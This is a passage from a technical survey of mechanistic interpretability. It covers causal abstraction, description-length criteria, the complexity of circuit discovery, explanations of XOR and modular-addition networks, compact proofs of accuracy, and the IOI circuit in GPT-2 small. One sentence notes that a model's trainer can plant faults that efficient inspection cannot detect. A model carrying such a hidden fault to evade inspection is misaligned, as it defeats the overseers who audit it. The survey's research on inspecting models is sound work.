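If unrestricted maps can make any algorithm fit, an obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained to use one of two algorithms for the same logical formula. One algorithm computes "(p and q) or (q and r)", and the other computes "q and (p or r)". At the layer where the training had placed the variables, linear maps gave the true algorithm a nearly perfect score and the false one about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished, so only the linear maps could reveal which algorithm a network used. But linear maps were bound to be sufficient here because the training had put each variable into its own neurons, and nobody knows beforehand whether an ordinary network is arranged that way.

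In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map connects them, however strange. An experimenter can use such a map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every such implementation explains much. People want an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried and after further training, and the choice of map affects how well it does so.

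They give an example of a strange map. Suppose a circuit computes $P$, and separately computes the final answer straight from the four inputs, without ever computing $Q$ on its own. A researcher can recover $Q$ by comparing $P$ with the final answer, and this recoding is reversible, so the algorithm with $P$ and $Q$ counts as implemented. But to change $P$ while leaving $Q$ alone, the researcher has to replace the rule that produces the final answer, because overwriting one value isn't enough. Many people would say that this circuit does not really work by comparing $P$ and $Q$.

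A child who has solved the same task with shapes and faces might next be given arrows in place of the faces. We can expect the right answer if the child has a general way of judging whether two things are the same, but not if a researcher could decode "same" from the child's brain only with an elaborate formula fitted to faces. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a map supports predictions when it picks out variables in a form that the system itself uses. They defend linear maps on this basis, since later parts of a network can easily read information in linear form. They also cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

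This is a reason to expect linear maps to work well, but it doesn't prove that networks store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, but they mention small recurrent networks that represent information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite more evidence against linearity, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A search with linear maps may miss a variable that a model stores nonlinearly, so a low score would not show that the variable is absent.

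Linear maps can also overfit. In some of the tests by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Probes raised the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn a concept that the model doesn't use, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. An accuracy score for causal abstraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which maps the researchers allowed and how far the test inputs differed from those used to fit the map.

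### Length against accuracy

Another way to rule out lookup tables is to charge for their length. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the account that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. Applied to an explanation $E$ of a model $M$, it gives

$$L(M) = L(E) + L(M \mid E)$$

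where $L(E)$ is the length of the explanation and $L(M \mid E)$ is the length of the corrections needed to get from the explanation to what the model really does. The first term measures complexity. The second measures how unfaithful the explanation is.

For example, suppose a model answers yes or no to 1,000 possible inputs. Listing all the answers takes 1,000 bits. A rule with exceptions may be shorter, and each exception costs about 10 bits, which is enough to pick out one input in 1,000. With invented lengths for the rules, the totals might be:

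| Explanation | Length in bits | Corrections in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all answers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One rule with 10 exceptions | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Two rules with 2 exceptions | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Three rules with no exceptions | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The two rules have the lowest total, even though they make two errors. Minimising the total is sensible with noisy data, where the last few exceptions may be accidents, but a network's behaviour contains no such noise and researchers can read it exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, rather than the one with the lowest total. A user would choose the two rules if two errors were tolerable and the three rules if none were.

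Their measure of faithfulness applies to parts as well as outputs. For every part $f$ that the explanation covers, someone who has only the explanation should be able to rebuild a version $\hat{f}$ that is close to the original:

$$d(f, \hat{f}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the largest error the user accepts. This condition excludes labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true of a part but useless for rebuilding it. If $\epsilon$ is zero, correct parts guarantee a correct whole, but otherwise small errors can grow as they pass through the network. An error of 0.01 that doubles at each of ten later layers ends up above 10, so a tolerance for the parts has to come with a calculation of the resulting error in the whole network.

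The user also has to choose $d$ and the inputs on which to measure it, and whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on those choices. An explanation that is perfect on ordinary inputs may fail on interventions, like the account of the "either" network that left out the two neurons that cancel. An average over typical requests could also hide two exceptions that happen to be the only dangerous requests in the set.

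The length of an explanation also depends on choices. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's complexity varies with the reader's goals and knowledge, and they replace it with an upper limit that a computer can calculate from the model's structure. Counting length still helps with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. If the alignment map counts as part of the explanation, a map that stores the answer to every intervention is far longer than a rotation, so two algorithms that both score 100% can differ greatly in total length. Counting length doesn't determine how many extra bits a better score justifies.

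### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a short and accurate explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this problem for networks made only of layers of neurons. They analyse many versions of the search for a circuit, some for a single input and others for all inputs. Examples include finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output by itself and finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output.

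They prove that many of these problems are intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. No such method exists for these intractable problems, assuming that P does not equal NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Many of the problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

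The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to try one by one. But a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem intractable. A computer can instantly sort a list of 144 names, which has far more possible orders. Proofs of hardness instead usually show how to turn any case of a problem already known to be hard into a network, so that a fast way to find the smallest circuit would also solve the original problem.

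The networks in such proofs are built to be difficult. The proofs show that no method is fast on all networks, but they don't establish how hard the search is on networks that training produces. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely solve cases with a great many variables when they check the design of computer chips. Trained networks may also be easier than the worst case, but only experience with them can show whether they are. Meanwhile, researchers who find a small circuit usually cannot guarantee that no smaller one exists.

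Easier goals can be tractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show this for finding a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If the neurons were removed one at a time, in any order, some single removal would break the output, because the full network gives the right output and we can assume that the empty one doesn't. A researcher can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about eight runs for 144 components. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, which may still contain many parts that do nothing.

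The worst case matters more if someone wants the network to be hard to inspect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a model can plant some faults that no efficient inspection will find.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it outputs 0 for at least one input". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single method can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. Some writers cite the theorem to claim that checking what an AI model will do is impossible in principle. The difficulty in the theorem comes from programs that accept inputs of any length and may run forever. If such a program has not yet given an answer, the time it has already run does not show whether it ever will.

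A fixed language model with a limited context is not in this position. It computes its next token in a limited number of steps, and it accepts only finitely many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 positions, the number of full-length inputs is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

A computer could in principle run the model on each possible input and check, for instance, whether the model ever ranks a particular token first. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check, because it would end with a correct answer.

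The check is infeasible in practice. If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe were a computer testing $10^{20}$ inputs a second, then after $10^{18}$ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would have tested $10^{118}$ inputs, a negligible fraction of the total. A smaller vocabulary or a shorter context would reduce the number of inputs, so this limit is less absolute than the one Rice's theorem would impose. Rice's theorem could become relevant to a model with unlimited external memory, but every real memory is finite.

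Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ accepts infinitely many inputs, yet a few lines of algebra prove that it always returns $n(n+1)/2$. A proof like this covers every input without running the program, and researchers have managed something similar for a few very small neural networks.

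## Small networks whose explanations can be counted or proved

In a very small network, researchers can list and test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one candidate passes the accepted tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

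### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

Researchers can find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, or start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match it. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

The researchers searched for circuits by testing every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, deleting everything else and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, a rule such as "and" or "or" that turns 0s and 1s into a 0 or a 1. This involves choosing a boundary below which activations count as 0 and above which they count as 1. The resulting gate also has to fit the gates already assigned to the neurons that feed into it. An average of 535.8 readings per circuit met these requirements, or 45,543 in total, not counting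 those that only swapped 0 and 1.

To search from the algorithm, they started with formulas for XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both are" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". They tested two formulas on this network, trying every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They called an assignment perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. Both formulas had perfect assignments, 159 in all after they removed those contained in a larger one. These assignments used plain groups of neurons, without the elaborate maps that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues relies on.

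The figure of 45,543 overstates the disagreement. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One neuron in the circuit's second layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when exactly one is 1. If the boundary between activations read as 0 and those read as 1 is below the middle level, the neuron computes "not both". If it is above the middle level, the neuron already computes XOR, and the output neuron may only have to copy the result.

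Other readings on the list differ less. In two of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" and the other computes "neither". The second-layer neuron combines these with "or" in one reading and copies "not both" in the other. The results could differ only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. If we count readings as different only when they give some neuron a different value on some input, the 24 readings reduce to six. Part of the remaining conflict comes from requiring every neuron to stand for 0 or 1. Saying that the second-layer neuron has three levels is compatible with both boundaries.

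### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The true number of readings is higher because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

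The researchers kept three neurons in each hidden layer and trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, but changes beyond that were not significant. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has fewer spare neurons for each one. Longer training reduced the number only modestly. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not depend on training.

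They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images from the MNIST dataset. It had 784 inputs, so they could not list all its circuits. They separated out its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits there that worked on the activations arriving from the earlier layers. Each of these forms a working circuit for the complete network when joined to all of the earlier layers.

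Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that small networks trained on toy tasks differ drastically from large language models, and that the problem might not carry over. But they think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve it, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They consider it more promising to make an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out, which the usual interchange tests do not require.

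### Whether there has to be only one

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a network. On this view, a second explanation that does so equally well doesn't undermine the first. They mention a dispute over distributed alignment search, the method for finding alignment maps. Critics argued that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still support prediction and control.

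Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it does little harm when the predictions agree everywhere.

Different explanations of a network often make the same predictions only on the tests that researchers have run. Any one of the XOR network's 85 circuits is enough to predict its output. But someone who wants to disable the computation by removing one neuron needs to know whether another circuit can take over, which a single circuit does not show. The reply therefore works for uses that the tests cover, and researchers who rely on it must say what those uses are.

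### When two interpretations count as the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can examine every possible model, so they estimate equivalence from samples.

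Sun and Toneva test whether two models work the same way. They alter components of model 1 that lie outside its circuit. These components should be irrelevant to the behaviour, so the altered copy should have the same interpretation as model 1. They then check whether the copy's activations are more similar to those of model 1 or model 2, measuring similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. They repeat this starting from model 2. If the models share an interpretation, the copies should be closer to their own originals only about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the copies are always closer to their own originals.

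They first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10, turned each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. On the task about Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, compared with 0.13 between the families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

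Researchers can use the method to show that two models probably work alike without knowing how either works. But it does not give them a way to choose among the many interpretations of one XOR network. They also need a circuit before they can use the method, because they have to know which components they can safely alter, and the XOR network had 85 circuits to choose from.

### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

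Competing explanations also turn up in ordinary research. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published several accounts of networks trained on modular addition, which gives the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by a number $n$. On a clock face, $n$ is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount the early history. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers and found wave patterns of three to eight frequencies in their weights and activations. For each frequency $f$, the network places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$ and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication:

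$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

They attributed the multiplication to the attention heads and supported the account with ablations. Others later named this algorithm the "clock".

In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed the attention so that it gave every position equal weight. They reported that such networks use a different algorithm, the "pizza", which adds the two points on the circle instead of the two angles:

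$$\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b = 2\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\right)$$

The sines follow the same pattern. On a clock face, the point midway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half of the answer, 6. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, but the answer is again 6, so later layers have to treat opposite directions alike. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A pizza therefore gives a strong signal when the two numbers are close together on the circle and a weak one when they are nearly opposite. Another frequency can supply the missing signal, because at twice the frequency 0 and 6 land on the same point.

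Zhong and colleagues reported the clock and pizza algorithms side by side even within a single network. This seemed to refute the universality hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If the hypothesis failed for a task this simple, researchers could learn little about one model from an explanation of another.

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that both algorithms follow one template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and remainder 1 when divided by 4, it can only be 5. Each remainder leaves several candidates, and together they leave one. The networks do this loosely, with neurons that respond to groups of neighbouring numbers on each frequency's circle. The score for a candidate answer $k$ is roughly

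$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k - a - b)\right)$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the frequencies the network has learned. For the right answer every cosine is 1. For $n = 59$ and the single frequency 1, the best wrong answer scores only 0.006 less than the right one. If the network adds the frequency 10, the gap grows to about 0.2. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

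They still regarded clocks and pizzas as different ways of filling in the template. In December 2025, much of the same team abandoned that view in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues). They downloaded one clock model and one pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, collected all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency, and looked at their activations before the neurons apply their simple rule. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same flat disc. Adding two points on a circle produces a disc, so the clock model looked like a pizza model.

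Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and found that the two attention designs were almost indistinguishable. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of it. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their theorem assumes that each first-layer neuron adds one wave for $a$ and one for $b$, and they support this assumption with measurements. Their results cover only modular addition.

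If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were correct about the circles and the frequencies but wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. Removing a frequency would harm both the clock and pizza algorithms, so this ablation cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues would be right that networks can add points on a circle, but wrong that the change in attention separates two algorithms.

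*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the single frequency of each neuron to the random weights it starts with. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a neuron in a model trained on a broader arithmetic task almost perfectly matches a wave predicted by theory. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from such waves, with randomly shifted starting points, gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This theorem is about a designed network, so to apply it to a trained network, a researcher has to show that the trained network is close enough to the design.

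### Three accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations where doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Turning a clock hand by 3 hours and then by 5 is the same as turning it by 8. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects also form a group. Researchers have trained networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in succession.

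In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and two colleagues proposed one algorithm for all groups. The account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues is a special case of it. The algorithm uses matrices, tables of numbers that can describe movements in space. For example, every shuffle of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron with the objects at its corners. Multiplying two matrices gives the combined movement. According to the paper, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two, and converts the product back into a shuffle.

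Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron deals with a set of shuffles called a coset, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined shuffle belongs to the set. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of shuffles outside the set. Together, many neurons could narrow the answer down to one shuffle.

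In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that two earlier explanations described real properties of the neurons but did not show how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' explanation allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make a network perform badly, and omitted a constant that the network adds to its scores.

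The tetrahedron shows how the accounts are related. A matrix that represents a shuffle moves corners onto corners, and all the shuffles that move one given corner to another form a coset. A neuron whose weights come from the corners therefore has both properties. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a neuron's weights for one input have both properties, they come from such a set of points. For shuffles of five objects, the simplest version has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

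This also explained why, in the earlier results, networks learned one four-dimensional family of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. The more common family's smallest set of points has 5 members and the rarer family's has 10, so the rarer mechanism needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a model for which that account could not be true, and the results also supported it. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, though failing them might have exposed a bad one. For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned explanations into proofs.

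### How an explanation becomes a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a simple task. A small transformer with one attention head reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The team trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

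A compact proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. It consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy for any network of this design. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the number of steps the program takes is a good measure of the proof's length.

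The simplest useful program tests the network on every sequence. It finds the exact accuracy, but it is slow, and for a large model it would never finish. A program that always returns 0 is fast and gives a correct lower bound on any network's accuracy, but the bound is uninformative. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a program that is fast and returns a high lower bound.

Gross and colleagues found that their networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Since attention takes a weighted average, a sequence with several different smaller numbers is no harder than the worst sequence that repeats just one of them. The program therefore does far less work, because it needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other.

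Using more of the explanation reduces the computation further. The attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last, so the program can look for the worst case of each separately instead of trying every combination. But it may then combine worst cases that can't occur together, which lowers the guarantee.

| What the program checks | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
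|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.92% | about $2^{47}$ |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about $2^{25}$ |
| Separate worst cases, with a correction for parts that hardly vary | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ |
| Separate worst cases, without the correction | 34.9% | about $2^{21}$ |

Checking only three different numbers takes about four million times fewer operations than checking everything, and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The correction in the third row also comes from the explanation. The program makes fewer impossible combinations because it separates the part of a quantity that barely changes from the part that changes more.

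Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. To measure understanding, they counted how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer. For example, the check of every sequence left about $2^{30}$, and the check with three different numbers left about $2^{14}$.

The explanation's accuracy mattered separately from length. Some proof strategies replace the network's attention calculation with the pattern "larger numbers get more attention". Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher when the network followed that pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The evidence linking accuracy to the guarantee is a set of correlations in one family of very small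 networks, and Gross and colleagues call some of it only suggestive.

### Testing the rival accounts with proofs

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the coset account with their own. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by at least 3 points and the differences can change that lead by at most 2, the real network must also give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead exceeds the possible change.

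They applied this to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five objects. Checking all 14,400 input pairs took 2.2 seconds on average, while the proof from their own account took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and nothing for about half. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good guarantee and found that many did not fit their account. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for all pairs of points varied. In others, some pairs had no neuron. The account fitted 55 of the 100 networks, and the average guarantee for those was 91.7%. All the networks had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had described, so looking for these properties would not have revealed that nearly half the networks worked differently.

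A failed proof does not refute an explanation, though, because there may be a successful proof that nobody has found. Translating a verbal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede they may have been unnecessarily pessimistic when they did this for the coset account. When a short proof does give a high guarantee, it counts strongly in the explanation's favour.

### Why small errors weaken the guarantee

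Every explanation omits something, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the omission could cause. Suppose an explanation leaves out ten small effects, each of which could shift the score by 0.1 in either direction. Together they would shift it by 1 if they all pushed the same way, but typically by about 0.3 if they were random and unrelated. In the random case, a network whose right answer leads by 0.5 would usually be right, but no proof could guarantee it without showing that the ten effects don't all push the same way.

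The problem gets worse when errors pass through several calculations. Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix behind the attention scores with a simple approximation. The actual error in the scores was small, but the worst case they could not rule out was orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee became useless. They avoided this by multiplying the matrices out, which makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, so the problem may persist even when researchers understand the main mechanism well.

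They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that also funded their project. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Roughly, the method treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. In the example with ten effects, the estimate would use the typical total of 0.3 unless somebody showed that the effects tend to act in the same direction.

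This would make good use of a partial explanation, since researchers could estimate the effect of the parts they don't understand without assuming the worst. But if an undiscovered connection makes the ten effects act in the same direction on certain inputs, the heuristic estimate will be too optimistic about those inputs.

The proofs so far cover only small networks, none of which is a language model. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied have no MLPs. Wu and colleagues proved guarantees for networks that have a hidden layer of neurons but no attention. They also report that Chun Hei Yip and others bounded the error of part of a modular addition network by treating its neurons as an approximation to an integral. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the network's size.

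### What a proof makes certain

If a compact proof is correct and the program ran correctly on the right weights, the network's accuracy on the stated inputs cannot be below the bound. That claim is infallible in the sense used here, but it covers only sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, with every sequence equally likely, and not longer sequences or numbers the network has never seen.

The bound is also lower than the networks' actual accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31% allows for up to about 790,000 errors in the 16.8 million sequences, but the average network makes only about 13,000. The bound also covers only accuracy. Gross and colleagues point out that their template works for any property that can be scored with a formula, but there is no such formula yet for "the answer is harmless".

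Proving the bound does not make the explanation certain. The program must return a correct bound whatever explanation it receives, so a mistaken explanation can still produce a true but low bound. A high bound from a fast program is good evidence that the explanation captures real structure, since it is hard to see how the program could otherwise skip so much work. However, another explanation might allow an equally fast program and an equally high bound.

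## Experiments that intervene on language models

Compact proofs do not yet work for language models, so researchers test explanations of these models with ablation and patching. They have most often re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to explain how GPT-2 small chooses a name. The model is tiny by today's standards, but this explanation is still a good case to study because so many people have tried to refute it.

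### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to end a sentence with the right name. In the earlier example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the right name is "Mary". A language model assigns every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's, and the difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

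They found the circuit with path patching, which changes one head's activation only along chosen routes to later components and holds the other heads at their ordinary values. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on. The 26 heads they found seem to identify the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

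| Type of head | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by a second route, using that copied information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
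| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

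For the S-inhibition heads, they separated two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal clearly matters more.

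Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal, and they skipped some checks for lack of time. The MLPs are a larger gap in their explanation. The model still did well after losing any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task after losing all the later ones together.

### The circuit's scores

With everything else ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion.

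In the completeness test, the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type. The 26-head circuit's performance stayed close to the full model's, but the small circuit's fell well below it. The researchers also ran a search that chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the model and the 26-head circuit, and the small circuit did about equally badly. These sets mixed heads of several types, and nobody had an interpretation of them.

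To test minimality, Wang and colleagues found, for each head, a set of other heads to remove first so that removing the head itself then changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. For some heads, the change was barely more than 1%.

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, as the explanation holds, then repeating both names should make it err more often. The researchers inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, for instance one about her having a good day, and the model then favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The result is still good evidence that repetition matters, but it does not fit an algorithm that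 discards every repeated name. Such an algorithm would have no name left to choose, and the model was still right 77% of the time.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to do the copying. Before the removal, four of the eight backup heads had behaved much like name movers, but two had attended equally to both names and one had favoured the wrong name. After the removal, one of the negative name movers switched from lowering the right name's score to raising it.

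Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score and a backup head adds nothing. If the backup adds 2.8 once the first head is ablated, the score drops by only 0.2. A small drop after ablating a head therefore shows that the model can do without it, but the model may still use that head when it is intact.

This differs from the redundancy in the "either" network, where A and B both operate all the time. Removing A and B together reveals that redundancy. A backup that changes its behaviour after the damage is harder to detect, and researchers have to hold the later heads at their ordinary values to see what the first head contributes directly. Path patching does this, which is why researchers could use it to find the name movers even though removing them made so little difference.

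The cause of the compensation is uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats compensation as a case of overdetermination, a wider problem in which several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. It proposes more targeted interventions, which help, but researchers can test only some of the combinations in which parts might replace each other.

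### Sentences that repeat both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on sentences where the three-step algorithm should fail. In one set, both names occur twice, and in the other, the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice.

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
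|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

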